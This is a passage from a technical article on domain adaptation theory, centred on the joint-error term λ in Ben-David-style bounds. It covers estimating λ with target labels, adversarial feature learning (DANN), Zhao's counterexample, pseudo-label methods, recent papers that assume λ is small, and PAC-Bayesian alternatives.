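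The 2006 defence is therefore a judgement about the task that we cannot check from the data, because the same data can arise whether λ is small or large. Dong and colleagues object that worst-case results emphasize "hard but rare" instances, and they average over a distribution of tasks instead. But source labels and unlabelled target inputs from one task do not show how rare the hard instances are.

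In the impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues ask that experts in the subject be able to assess any assumption about adaptation. The assumption that λ is small does not meet this requirement well. Someone who knows email may be confident that users agree about what is spam, but this supports only covariate shift. That person would find it much harder to judge whether one set of weights on 1,600 words and word pairs would work for both the current users and the new one. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) lists as an open problem which assumptions make sense in practice.

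### What the source labels establish

Source labels do give a lower limit on λ. The best joint classifier h* belongs to H, so its source error is at least the smallest source error in H, and its target error cannot be negative:

λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) ≥ min_{h∈H} ε_S(h)

In Example 8 both sides are 0.05. Without further assumptions the data cannot support a higher limit, because the target labels may agree with the best source classifier everywhere.

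This limit can show that a class is unsuitable. If every classifier in H has a source error of at least 0.3, then λ is also at least 0.3, and the bound is at least 0.6 for every classifier, even with no divergence. But source labels cannot show that λ is small. In the example with alternating points, λ was 0.99 even though a classifier in H had a source error of 0.

Even the lower limit on λ is hard to establish, because it requires knowing the smallest source error of any filter in H. If the provider's trained filter errs on 4% of source mail, λ could be below 0.04, since H may contain a better filter that training did not find.

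## Measuring the joint error with target labels

The provider could estimate λ if it had labels for some of the new user's mail. But as Ben-David and colleagues explain in their 2010 article, nothing in general connects the two labelling functions, so the provider has to estimate the target error of the best joint classifier h* from target labels alone. With enough labels to do this accurately, they write, there would be no need to adapt a source classifier.

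Hoeffding's inequality gives a figure for "enough". If someone picks a classifier and then measures its error on n random labelled target examples, the measured error differs from the true error by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). For a margin of 0.02 and 95% confidence,

n = ln(40) / (2 · 0.02²) ≈ 4,600

This number allows for any error rate. If the classifier gets about 5% of target mail wrong, only about 460 labels are enough under the usual normal approximation.

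Either way, the provider could use the same labels to test the filter it plans to deploy. This would give the filter's target error to within 0.02, with no further assumption. Testing h* gives only one component of λ, and the bound for the deployed filter still includes its source error and the divergence. An estimate of λ has the advantage of applying to every classifier in H, but the labels can also be used to test many classifiers. If the provider tested 100 filters on the same 4,600 messages, the margin that covers all of them at once would grow only from 0.02 to 0.03.

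The calculation also assumes that the provider already knows which classifier is h*. Finding it takes more labels from both domains.

### Training one classifier on both domains

Researchers often have target labels because benchmark datasets include them, and they can check afterwards whether λ was small. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Set aside part of the labelled data from each domain.
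2. Train one classifier from H on the rest, giving the two domains equal weight.
3. Measure this classifier's error on the held-out data from each domain and add the two errors.

Since λ is the smallest combined error in H, the combined error of the trained classifier h′ is at least λ. Apart from sampling error, the procedure therefore gives an upper bound on λ. If λ is 0.05 but the trained classifier errs on 4% of source mail and 7% of target mail, the estimate is 0.11.

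How far the estimate exceeds λ depends on the class and the training method. Enlarging H can only lower λ, but a larger class may overfit a small labelled sample, which raises the estimate. A low estimate from enough held-out data is good evidence that λ is small, but a high one may only be the result of poor training. A poorly trained separator makes the proxy A-distance too low, so a bound computed from both estimates may be too high or too low.

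An upper estimate of λ is enough for the bound because any classifier in H can take the place of h*. If h′ replaces h*, the bound for every filter includes ε_T(h′), so it is never less than the target error of h′. The guarantee for h′ is therefore at least as good as any the provider gets for another filter in this way, and h′ is the one to deploy.

In *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022) applied the procedure to handwritten digits, pictures of objects in several styles, product reviews, and pairs of text passages labelled by how they relate. They trained on 80% of the labelled data and tested on the rest. They then added an allowance from Hoeffding's inequality, √(ln(80)/(2n)) for n held-out examples, to each held-out error to get an upper limit on λ that holds with 95% probability. The limits varied widely, and many were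 large.

Small test sets may account for much of this. There are about 4,000 reviews across four product types, and Sicilia and colleagues split each type in half. If the types are equally common, each half has about 500 reviews, of which 100 are held out. The two allowances then add up to 0.30, which would be the upper limit even for a classifier that made no mistakes in either domain. Sicilia and colleagues also reported the lowest limit from three training runs, which they acknowledge is too optimistic.

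Sicilia and colleagues prefer a sample version of λ, which they call adaptability. It is the lowest combined error that any classifier in H achieves on the two samples. Adding one classifier's training errors on those samples gives an upper limit on adaptability without a correction for sampling error. These limits were mostly close to 0, and most of those above about 0.3 came from language datasets, where they think the labels are less certain. They infer that adaptability is very often small.

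That inference holds for the samples but not necessarily for the domains. One of their tests pairs real digits with random pixels that have random labels. If all ten labels are equally likely, every classifier errs on 90% of new random images, so λ is at least 0.9. But if a network memorized the training images and their labels, λ computed on those images would be 0.

Their bound on target error remains valid in such a case because its divergence term also uses the samples, and a class that can memorize any labels puts that term at its maximum, which makes the bound vacuous. Many of the divergences that Sicilia and colleagues estimated for digits were near the maximum. A sample version of λ close to 0 is therefore weak evidence that λ itself is small when the class is flexible enough to memorize.

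### Labelling functions as distributions

*On the analysis of adaptability in multi-source domain adaptation* (Redko, Habrard and Sebban, 2019) takes a different approach that needs several labelled sources and a few target labels. The survey by Redko and colleagues describes this work as a first analysis of how to estimate λ consistently, meaning that the estimate approaches the true value as the amount of data grows.

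The method rescales each labelling function so that its values add up to 1 over the input space, which gives a probability distribution concentrated where the label 1 is likely. It rescales a classifier in the same way and defines the classifier's error in a domain as the squared Wasserstein distance between its distribution and that of the domain's labelling function. The best joint classifier then minimizes a weighted sum of squared distances to the rescaled labelling functions, so it is their Wasserstein barycentre. A barycentre averages positions instead of probabilities. For example, the barycentre of the uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [2, 3] is the uniform distribution on [1, 2], whereas an ordinary average would put half of its probability on each of the original intervals.

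Redko and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, the barycentre exists and is unique, and its estimate from samples converges to it. For one-dimensional inputs, they also bound the difference between the estimated and true values of their λ. Part of this bound shrinks only as the number of source domains grows, no matter how many examples each domain has.

In their first experiment, two sources and a target had nearly the same labelling rule, with 600 labelled source points and 40 labelled target points. The estimated joint error was 0.008. When they flipped the target labels, it rose to 0.056, while the Wasserstein distances between source and target inputs stayed the same.

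The second experiment used two classes of points shaped like interlocking half-moons. The first source had 300 points, and four more sources were copies rotated by up to 15° in either direction. The target had 20 points, rotated by anything from 0° to 360°. At 180° the target inputs are close to the source inputs again, but nearby points have opposite labels. The estimate of λ rose and fell with the target error of a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the sources. Two measures of distance between the inputs did not follow this error, because they don't use labels.

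These experiments show that a few target labels can reveal a conflict between labelling rules that unlabelled data cannot. However, testing a source-trained classifier on 40 labelled target examples would also reveal it directly. If the classifier got all 40 wrong, Hoeffding's inequality would put its true target error above 0.78 with 95% confidence.

The estimate also can't replace λ in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, because it is a squared distance, not an error rate. When the target labels are flipped and the two domains have similar inputs, every classifier has a combined error close to 1, but the estimate was 0.056. The minimum is also taken over all distributions, so it does not depend on H.

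Two earlier examples show how much the quantities can differ. For identical domains with 10% label noise, λ was 0.2, but the labelling functions are the same, so their distance from the barycentre is 0. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, with a source on [−1, 0] and a target on [1, 2], one interval classifier was right everywhere, so λ was 0. The inputs with label 1 lie 1.5 apart in the two domains, so the barycentre is 0.75 from each, and the squared distances sum to 1.125. The method therefore measures how far the inputs with label 1 have moved, which may be useful, but it does not measure the error of a joint classifier.

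### Training on a weighted mix

A provider with some target labels can also use them for training. Suppose the new user has marked a few messages. The provider now has m labelled messages, of which a fraction β come from her, and it chooses the filter ĥ in H that minimizes

α · (training error on target mail) + (1 − α) · (training error on source mail)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. When α = β, every message counts equally. A larger α gives each of the new user's messages more influence than anyone else's.

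Theorem 3 of the 2010 article compares ĥ with h_T*, the classifier in H with the lowest target error. Let ε_α(h) be the weighted average α ε_T(h) + (1 − α) ε_S(h). It differs from the target error by (1 − α) times the gap between the source and target errors, and the gap is at most ½ d_HΔH + λ. Therefore

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_α(ĥ) + (1 − α)(½ d_HΔH + λ)

≤ ε_α(h_T*) + R + (1 − α)(½ d_HΔH + λ)

≤ ε_T(h_T*) + R + 2(1 − α)(½ d_HΔH + λ)

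The middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest weighted training error. R is the allowance for sampling error in the labelled data:

R = 4 √( α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β) ) · √( ( 2v ln(2(m + 1)) + 2 ln(8/δ) ) / m )

If the provider estimates the divergence from unlabelled mail, the bound needs a further allowance for that.

The first square root in R equals 1 when α = β and grows as α moves away from β. With 1,000 target messages and 9,000 source messages, it is 1 at α = 0.1, about 1.7 at α = 0.5 and 3.2 at α = 1. A higher weight on the target makes the training error less reliable because it depends on fewer messages, but it also reduces how much the difference between the domains adds to the bound.

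λ enters the bound with the factor 2(1 − α). Target labels thus reduce the effect of λ without revealing its value, and at α = 1 it disappears. At α = 0 its factor is 2, while the original bound has a factor of 1. Ben-David and colleagues describe the two bounds as identical at α = 0 apart from the use of training error, but Theorem 3 is looser. In the first example with spam scores, where the original bound was 0.3, Theorem 3 limits the target error to 2 · (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.6 even with unlimited source data.

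### The best weight

Ben-David and colleagues choose α to minimize the bound. They simplify the sampling term by dropping constants and logarithms, and write A for the total divergence, which is half the HΔH-divergence plus its sampling allowance plus λ. With m_T target labels and m_S source labels, the quantity to minimize is

√( v ( α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S ) ) + (1 − α) A

When m_T is at least v/A², the minimum is at α = 1, and the provider should ignore the source labels however many there are. With fewer target labels the best weight is

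α* = ( m_T / (m_T + m_S) ) · ( 1 + m_S / √( (m_S + m_T) v/A² − m_S m_T ) )

If A is 0, this reduces to β, so every example counts equally.

For v = 1,601 and A = 0.715, with λ taken as 0, the switch to target data alone comes at 1,601/0.715² ≈ 3,130 target labels. If λ were 0.1, A would be 0.815 and the switch would come at about 2,410 labels.

Between these two numbers, the best weight on the target depends heavily on λ. With 2,800 target labels and a million source labels, for example, it is 0.15 if λ = 0 and 1 if λ = 0.1. But the quantity being minimized differs fairly little between these two weights. If λ = 0, it is 0.73 at a weight of 0.15 and 0.76 at a weight of 1. If λ = 0.1, the values are 0.81 and 0.76. A developer who guesses λ wrongly therefore loses little by this measure.

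In Ben-David and colleagues' formula, the best α is always less than 1 when m_T is below v/A², although it approaches 1 as the source sample shrinks. This is because the slope of the quantity to be minimized at α = 1 is √(v/m_T) − A, which is then positive and doesn't depend on m_S. The formula therefore does not imply the second threshold they describe, below which they say a source sample is too small and should be ignored even when there are few target labels.

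The figure of 3,130 illustrates the trade-off but omits Theorem 3's constants and logarithms. With these restored, a million labelled examples in total and δ = 0.05, the switch comes at about 360,000 target labels. At that point the theorem still allows the target error to exceed the lowest in the class by 1.43, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem also applies only to a weight α fixed in advance. Blitzer and colleagues note that covering every α at once adds another logarithmic factor.

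### The sentiment experiment

Ben-David and colleagues tested the trade-off on Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, electronics, and kitchen goods. The task was to predict whether a review was positive (four or five stars) or negative (one or two), and they discarded three-star reviews. The features were the counts of the 1,600 words and word pairs mentioned earlier, rescaled to add up to 1 for each review. They trained linear classifiers with different weights α and measured the classifiers' error on clothing reviews, which were always the target.

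For comparison, they computed the simplified bound with the constant 1,601 and a distance between domains estimated from a trained linear separator. They left out λ, arguing that it is negligible for this task because a single classifier, with positive weights for positive words and negative weights for negative words, probably works well for all products. This is plausible, but they report no measurement of λ. They had labelled reviews from every domain, so they could have made an upper estimate by training one classifier on two domains.

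The distances come from the conference version by Blitzer and colleagues. Their scale runs from 0 for domains the separator cannot tell apart to 1 for domains it separates perfectly, so each distance represents half the divergence. The table applies the formulas above to these distances. The best weights are for 2,500 source reviews and 1,000 target reviews.

| Source | Distance from clothing | Switch to target data alone, λ = 0 | The same, λ = 0.1 | Best weight on target, λ = 0 | The same, λ = 0.1 |
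|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen goods | 0.336 | 14,180 | 8,420 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Electronics | 0.447 | 8,010 | 5,350 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| DVDs | 0.715 | 3,130 | 2,410 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Books | 0.780 | 2,630 | 2,070 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Leaving out λ matters most for the closest source. A joint error of 0.1 lowers the switch by about 40% for kitchen goods and about 20% for books, because the total is smaller for kitchen goods and the joint error is a larger share of it. The best weights change much less, at least for these sample sizes.

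The simplified bound and the test error had similarly shaped curves, both roughly convex in α. In every case, the weight that minimized the bound also gave a low test error. More distant sources led to higher test error. With more target reviews, the error fell and the best weight on the target rose. Blitzer and colleagues used a single constant for all the curves because, as they point out, choosing a different one for each curve would have let them place that curve's minimum anywhere.

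Ben-David and colleagues warn that the plotted bounds are "not meant to be numerical proxies for the true error". For DVDs, with 2,500 source and 1,000 target reviews, the simplified bound is never below about 1.1, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. They also say they had far too little data for the full theorem to give meaningful numbers.

The match in shape supports the trade-off between a small accurate sample and a large biased one, and it suggests that the simplified bound is a reasonable way to choose α before training. But it is not evidence that λ is small, because λ and the distance appear in the formula only as a sum, multiplied by 1 − α. Adding 0.1 to λ has the same effect on the curve as adding 0.1 to the distance, and the curve stays convex in both cases.

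Omitting λ can change whether the formula uses source data at all. Ben-David and colleagues illustrate the switch to target data alone with plots for different numbers of source reviews. In the conference version, these plots use DVDs as the source and 2,500 target reviews. With λ = 0, the switch comes at 3,130 target reviews, so the formula still gives 2,500 source reviews a weight of about 0.09. With λ = 0.1, the switch comes at 2,410, so the source reviews should get no weight.

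## The joint error when the features are learned

In the original bound the inputs are fixed, so λ is a fixed property of two domains and a class H. A neural network changes this. Its early layers turn each raw input into features, its last layers classify the features, and training adjusts both. Write g for the map from inputs to features, called the representation, and h for the classifier on top, so that the network as a whole is h∘g. For any g, the earlier proof works with features in place of inputs:

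ε_T(h∘g) ≤ ε_S(h∘g) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S^g, D_T^g) + λ_g

λ_g = min_{h∈H} ( ε_S(h∘g) + ε_T(h∘g) )

Here D_S^g is the distribution of g(x) when x comes from D_S, D_T^g is its counterpart for the target, and H contains classifiers that act on features. The divergence and the joint error now both depend on g.

A good representation can lower the joint error. In an earlier example, the label was 1 only between 0.45 and 0.55, and no threshold could express this rule, so λ was 0.2. With the feature g(x) = 1 − |x − 0.5|, a threshold of 0.95 classifies every input correctly, so λ_g = 0. But a representation g can also raise the joint error if it maps inputs with different labels to the same features, because no classifier on those features can tell the inputs apart. If H contains every classifier, λ_g is never lower than λ on the raw inputs.

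One could instead apply the bound once to the class of all networks h∘g. The joint error is then the smallest λ_g that any representation allows. Training changes neither this joint error nor the divergence for the class, which is usually close to its maximum for a flexible network. A bound that uses the small divergence of one trained representation must also use that representation's λ_g.

### The adversarial objective

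Ganin and colleagues built their domain-adversarial network (DANN) from three parts: the feature map g, a label classifier h, and a domain classifier c that guesses from the features whether an input came from the source or the target. Training solves

min_{g,h} max_c [ L_S(h∘g) − w · L_dom(c∘g) ]

where L_S is the loss on source labels, L_dom is the domain classifier's loss and w is a positive weight. The domain classifier tries to make L_dom small, while g tries to make it large and L_S small. A "gradient reversal layer" between g and c lets ordinary training software do both at once. It passes the features on unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back, so each step that improves c also pushes g towards features that confuse it. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014), an earlier version with a linear domain classifier, describes the objective as a trade-off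 between source risk and divergence. (The λ in its formula is the weight w, not the joint error.)

The losses L_S and L_dom address the source error and the divergence, two of the bound's three terms. Ganin and colleagues call the third term, the joint error, β and write that the target error can be low only when β is low. A few lines later they conclude that, with features that hide the domain, a hypothesis with low source error "will, according to Theorem 2, perform well on the target data". That follows only if β is small for those features. The objective doesn't keep β small, and it couldn't do so directly because L_S and L_dom use no target labels.

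The omission matters most when training succeeds. If training brings both the source error and the divergence to 0, the upper and lower bounds given earlier are equal, and the target error is λ_g.

### Zhao and colleagues' counterexample

A constant g makes the divergence 0 for any two domains, but it also makes the source labels impossible to predict, so it would score poorly on the objective. To show that adaptation can fail even when both terms of the objective are 0, Zhao and colleagues used the two domains described earlier. The source is uniform on [−1, 0] with label 1 above −½, and the target is uniform on [1, 2] with label 1 below 3/2. With interval classifiers, λ = 0 for these domains.

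The representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains become uniform on [0, 1], so no classifier can tell them apart. But source features above ½ are now labeled 1 and those below it 0, while the target labels are reversed. Any classifier's output for a feature is therefore wrong in exactly one domain, so its source and target errors add up to 1. This means that λ_g = 1 and that a classifier with no source error has a target error of 1.

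The problem disappears if g still adds 1 to source inputs but sends each target input x to 2 − x, which reverses the order of the target inputs. The table compares this mirror map with the original shift map on four inputs.

| Input | Domain | Label | Feature under the shift map | Feature under the mirror map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | source | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | source | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
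| 1.2 | target | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.8 | target | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The feature distributions are identical under either map, and so is the source loss. The adversarial objective therefore has the same value for both, although one gives a target error of 1 and the other 0. A preference for simple networks would not obviously favor the map with zero target error, since a single layer of three rectified linear units can compute either map.

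The next table gives the terms of the bound for a classifier with no source error, with H the class of intervals.

| | Raw inputs | Shift map | Mirror map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ d_HΔH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| λ_g | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bound on target error | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Actual target error | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The shift map leaves the total bound unchanged but moves all of it from the estimable divergence term to λ, which the developer cannot estimate. It also raises the target error, because an interval that fits the source errs on at most half of the target on the raw inputs but on all of it after the shift. Combining the divergence after the shift with the λ of the raw inputs would give a bound of 0 for a classifier that is wrong on every target input.

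Assuming covariate shift on the raw inputs does not keep the joint error small here, because the assumption need not hold for the learned features. The raw domains share no inputs, so a single labelling rule can apply to both, but after the shift map every feature has opposite labels in the two domains.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on four transfers among the handwritten digit datasets MNIST and USPS and the house-number dataset SVHN. Target accuracy rose steeply in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. They attribute the decline to differences in digit frequencies between the datasets, since they prove that identical feature distributions force a positive joint error when label proportions differ. The pattern is consistent with that explanation, but overfitting to the source could produce a similar curve, and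 they tracked the accuracy of one network without measuring λ_g.

### Measurements on trained features

Two papers from 2019 did measure it. Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Adversarial Training*, used VisDA-2017, a benchmark whose source consists of synthetic images and whose target consists of real ones. They took features from three networks:

- ResNet-50, an image network pre-trained on the ImageNet collection, with no adaptation.
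- DANN.
- Maximum Classifier Discrepancy (MCD), in which two classifiers try to disagree on target inputs while the features change to make them agree.

Liu and colleagues trained a new classifier on each set of features, using source and target labels together, and added its source and target errors. The sum was substantially higher for DANN and MCD than for the unadapted ResNet-50. They show the errors in a bar chart and give no numbers in the text.

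Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability vs. Discriminability*, compared ResNet-50 with a DANN that started from the same pre-trained network. They trained a small neural network on each set of features and plotted its source error, target error and the average of the two. The small network did worse on DANN's features. Their slides give no values for the bars either, but the scale ends at 0.35 and the joint error is twice the average, so the joint-error estimates were below 0.7. A second measure, which compares the spread between classes with the spread within them, also favoured ResNet-50. They computed it on four transfers in Office-31, a dataset of 31 kinds of office object photographed in different settings.

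Chen and colleagues traced the loss to the directions in which the features vary most. Only these directions seemed to carry over from one domain to the other, and adversarial training strengthened them at the expense of weaker directions that help to separate the classes. Their remedy, batch spectral penalization, computes the singular values of each batch of source and target features, which measure how much the features vary in each direction. It then adds the squares of the largest singular values to the training loss. The survey *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) presents this method as an answer to a general trade-off between how well features transfer across domains and how well they separate classes.

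A higher joint error did not make adversarial training useless. Chen and colleagues report the following average target errors over six Office-31 transfers.

| Method | Average target error |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on source labels only | 23.9% |
| DANN | 17.8% |
| DANN with batch spectral penalization | 12.3% |

DANN lowered the target error even though its features were harder to classify with full labels. This can happen because λ_g describes a classifier trained with target labels, and a classifier trained on the source alone can do far worse. Aligning the domains reduced the target error by more than the loss of class structure increased it. That loss still limits the improvement, because a classifier with no source error cannot have a target error below λ_g.

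How far a trained classifier's combined error exceeds λ_g depends on how easy the features are to train on. Liu and colleagues found that the singular values of DANN's weight matrices were more spread out than ResNet-50's, which they took as a sign of distorted and badly conditioned features. Training on such features is harder, so part of the measured rise may come from a poorer fit rather than from a larger λ_g. The two results are also not independent, since Mingsheng Long and Jianmin Wang co-wrote both papers, which appeared at the same conference.

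Later papers often cite these findings, but no one appears to have published a repetition since 2025 with current pre-trained models. The evidence that λ_g grows in practice therefore comes from ResNet-50 and adversarial methods of 2016 to 2018. It is an open question whether features from models pre-trained on much larger datasets would lose as much.

### Freezing the features

Liu and colleagues responded by keeping g fixed instead of training the features. In the slides for their paper, they reason that nobody can minimize λ without target labels, but that one can at least stop it from getting worse. Their method creates artificial feature vectors between the domains by moving each feature vector, typically in ten small steps, in the direction that most confuses the domain classifier, with a penalty for moving too far. Source features also move towards points where the label classifier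 is likely to be wrong. The label classifier then learns to give moved source features their original labels, and to give moved target features the same output as before the move.

Liu and colleagues call this "guaranteed adaptability". λ_g is guaranteed to stay at its value for the pre-trained features, which may already be high. Freezing g also fixes the divergence between the two feature distributions, although they argue that the artificial examples help to control this term. For a fixed class H, only the source error term in the bound can still change. If the method improves on ordinary source training, it does so by choosing a better classifier from those with similar source error, and the bound is about the same for all of these.

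### Pseudo-labels

Other methods try to reduce λ_g with pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model assigns to the unlabelled target inputs. Let λ̂ be the joint error computed with pseudo-labels in place of the true target labels, and let ρ be the fraction of target inputs with a wrong pseudo-label. Replacing the labels changes the target error of any classifier by at most ρ, so

|λ̂ − λ_g| ≤ ρ

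If one pseudo-label in ten is wrong (ρ = 0.1) and λ̂ = 0.04, then λ_g is at most 0.14. But ρ is hard to find. When the pseudo-labels are the network's own predictions, ρ is the network's target error, which the bound was supposed to limit. The network also has zero error against its own predictions, so λ̂ is at most its source error. A spam filter that errs on 4% of source mail gives λ̂ ≤ 0.04 even for a user who wants exactly the messages it marks as spam. In the counterexample with the shift map, a classifier with no source error gives λ̂ = 0, although λ_g = 1.

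Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, build such a method on a bound of their own. They define a combined domain U, whose input distribution is the average of D_S and D_T and whose labelling function f_U is the average of f_S and f_T. Their inequality is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ¼ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + 2ε_U(h, f_U)

The last term takes the place of λ and depends on h itself, so training can act on it, whereas λ belongs to an ideal classifier that nobody has. But for a classifier that outputs 0 or 1,

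2ε_U(h, f_U) = ½ [ ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) + ε_S(h, f_T) + ε_T(h, f_S) ]

so the right-hand side of the inequality contains half of the target error it is meant to bound. The inequality also needs an assumption about f_T, for instance that it belongs to H. Suppose the domains share no inputs, H contains only the two constant classifiers, f_S is 0 everywhere, and f_T is 1 on target inputs and 0 on source inputs. The classifier that always outputs 0 then has a target error of 1, while the right-hand side is ½.

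To make the last term computable, Park and colleagues replace f_T with pseudo-labels and add the pseudo-labels' error rate, ρ, to the bound. If the pseudo-labels are the predictions of h, then ρ = ε_T(h), and the bound on the target error is the target error itself plus something non-negative. If the pseudo-labels come from an earlier version of the network, the bound for the new version contains the unknown target error of the old one.

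The training method pools source inputs with their labels and target inputs with their pseudo-labels. A contrastive loss then pulls together the features of inputs with the same label, whichever domain they come from, and pushes the others apart. When the classes are equally common, this raises a lower bound on the information that features carry about labels. Correct pseudo-labels make the classes easier to separate in both domains at once, which a small λ_g requires. But the loss pulls a target input towards the wrong source class if its pseudo-label is wrong. After the shift map, every pseudo-label is wrong, so contrastive training would only reinforce the mismatch between target inputs and source classes.

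Pseudo-labels can still work well, and Park and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on two image benchmarks. Suppose the target features form one compact group per class, and 80% of the pseudo-labels in each group are right. A classifier too simple to fit the scattered mistakes will give each group its majority label, which reduces the error from 20% to 0. If most labels in a group are wrong, the same step makes them all wrong. The method therefore relies on most pseudo-labels in each group being right, and unlabelled data cannot confirm this.

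### How papers of 2026 treat the term

Many papers still cite the bound, assume that λ is small and try to reduce the divergence. *Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a corollary that begins "Assume that the ideal joint error λ is small." Its method gives each target input its most probable class as a pseudo-label, then moves the input's features and prediction towards the source averages for that class. Inputs get more weight if their predictions are confident or their features are already near those averages. This weighting protects against wrong pseudo-labels only when the classifier is unsure of them. After the shift map, a classifier can be confident about nearly every target input, and the target features lie exactly where the source features lie, so the inputs it gets wrong would also have high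 weights.

Ding and colleagues link their training loss to the HΔH-divergence by an inequality with an unspecified constant ξ. Since the divergence never exceeds 2, the inequality holds for any features if ξ = 2, but the bound on target error is then at least 1. Their guarantee therefore needs both ξ and λ to be small, but neither is measured during training. Adaptation also updates the feature extractor, so λ_g can change even though the corollary assumes it is small.

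*From Approximation to Emergence* also uses the divergence to motivate domain-adversarial features, and calls λ the "shared-solution error". *Beyond Normal References* (2026), on detecting anomalies from a few examples, keeps a joint error in its bound, then considers the special case where some predictor has no error on either the target or a weighted mixture of sources. It states that the target error then depends only on the source risk and an estimation term. In general, this conclusion also requires a small divergence, because in earlier examples λ was 0 but classifiers that were perfect on the source were wrong on the whole target.

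*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses both contrastive and adversarial training to learn features, then freezes them and fits a classifier to the source labels. Under its assumptions, the expected excess risks on the source and the target are equal. No method could achieve this for arbitrary target labels, so the assumptions must restrict how the target labels relate to the source labels, as a small λ does in the original bound.

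*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* instead moves the label mismatch out of λ and into a divergence between joint distributions of inputs and labels. Its setting has several labelled sources and no target data during training. In the paper's example, one hospital has more cases of pneumonia and another has more cases of enlarged hearts. Aligning their scans could match the features of one disease with those of the other, which is how the shift map raises λ_g. The paper's bound therefore has a separate term for the difference between source and target label probabilities at each input. Its method makes average predictions for each class agree across the sources.

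This bound still includes the joint error, the lowest combined source and target error in H, and its new term may not measure the mismatch in labels. The divergence uses functions m(x, y) = y·h(x), with labels and predictions coded as −1 and 1, so m equals 1 where h is right. Two such functions differ at an input exactly when their classifiers differ there, whatever the label is. If disagreement sets have the same meaning as in HΔH, the new term is 0 even when the two domains have opposite labels, and the joint error contains the whole conflict. Comparing the domains on single functions m would measure the mismatch, because the probability that m = 1 is the accuracy of h. Half of that divergence is the largest difference between source and target error for any classifier in H, and computing it requires target labels.

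## Bounds that replace the joint-error term

The joint error λ is in the bound because the proof uses h*, a classifier that has to do well in both domains. Other proofs produce a different term in its place. A provider without target labels still has to assume something about that term, but some of these assumptions are easier to judge than others, and some of the bounds are tighter.

### Averages over pairs of classifiers

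Germain and colleagues replaced the single classifier h with a probability distribution ρ over H. To label a message, the filter draws a classifier from ρ and uses its answer. Let ε_T(ρ) be the average target error of a classifier drawn this way. Let d_T(ρ) be the probability that two classifiers drawn independently from ρ disagree on a random target input, and b_T(ρ) the probability that both are wrong. Define ε_S(ρ), d_S(ρ) and b_S(ρ) in the same way for the source. Averaging the earlier identity for two classifiers over random pairs gives, in either domain,

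ε(ρ) = ½ d(ρ) + b(ρ)

Subtracting the source version from the target version leads to the bound

ε_T(ρ) ≤ ε_S(ρ) + ½ |d_T(ρ) − d_S(ρ)| + λ_ρ

where λ_ρ = |b_T(ρ) − b_S(ρ)| takes the place of λ. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* calls |d_T(ρ) − d_S(ρ)| the domain disagreement. It is an average over pairs, so unlabelled samples are enough to estimate it, and nobody has to search for the worst pair.

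When the domains are identical, λ_ρ is 0. In the earlier example with identical domains and 10% label noise, the new bound for the best classifier is therefore 0.1, its true error, while the bound with λ is 0.3. But measuring λ_ρ requires labels from both domains, as the paper notes of such terms, and λ_ρ depends on the classifiers the learner has chosen. If ρ puts all its weight on one classifier h, two classifiers drawn from ρ never disagree, and λ_ρ = |ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)|. The bound is then trivial, because it limits the target error to the source error plus the difference between the two.

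Spreading ρ over several classifiers makes part of the difference measurable without labels. In the earlier example with four inputs, the classifiers x1 and x2 agree on the whole source and disagree on the whole target, and x2 gives the true labels. Suppose ρ gives each of them probability ½. Two classifiers drawn independently from ρ then disagree on a target input with probability ½ and are both wrong with probability ¼. The bound is 0 + ¼ + ¼ = ½, which is the average target error. The first ¼ comes from the disagreement and can be estimated from unlabelled data, but the second depends on which classifier is right, so estimating it requires target labels.

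Target disagreement also limits the error without any assumption. Two classifiers that disagree cannot both be wrong, so b_T(ρ) lies between 0 and 1 − d_T(ρ), and

½ d_T(ρ) ≤ ε_T(ρ) ≤ 1 − ½ d_T(ρ)

In the example, the unlabelled target data alone put the average error between ¼ and ¾.

A small λ does not imply a small λ_ρ, nor the reverse. In the four-input example, λ is 0, but λ_ρ is 1 if ρ contains only x1. If two domains have the same inputs but correct thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, λ is 0.2. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 errs on 10% of each domain, so λ_ρ is 0 if ρ contains only that classifier.

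For linear classifiers, *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* takes ρ to be a normal distribution over weight vectors, centred on a vector w. The majority vote over ρ is then the linear classifier with weights w, and its error is at most twice the average error over ρ. The allowance for sampling error depends on the length of w instead of the number of features. If w has length 10 and the average error on 10,000 labelled source messages is 0.05, the true average source error is at most 0.11 with 95% probability. For 1,600 word features, the guarantee based on VC dimension would add about 1.5 to the measured error. The paper's algorithm, PBDA, balances the source error, the domain disagreement and a penalty on the length of w, but leaves out λ_ρ.

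The paper also proves a bound that compares the domains by a ratio. In its simplest form,

ε_T(ρ) ≤ ½ d_T(ρ) + β · b_S(ρ) + η

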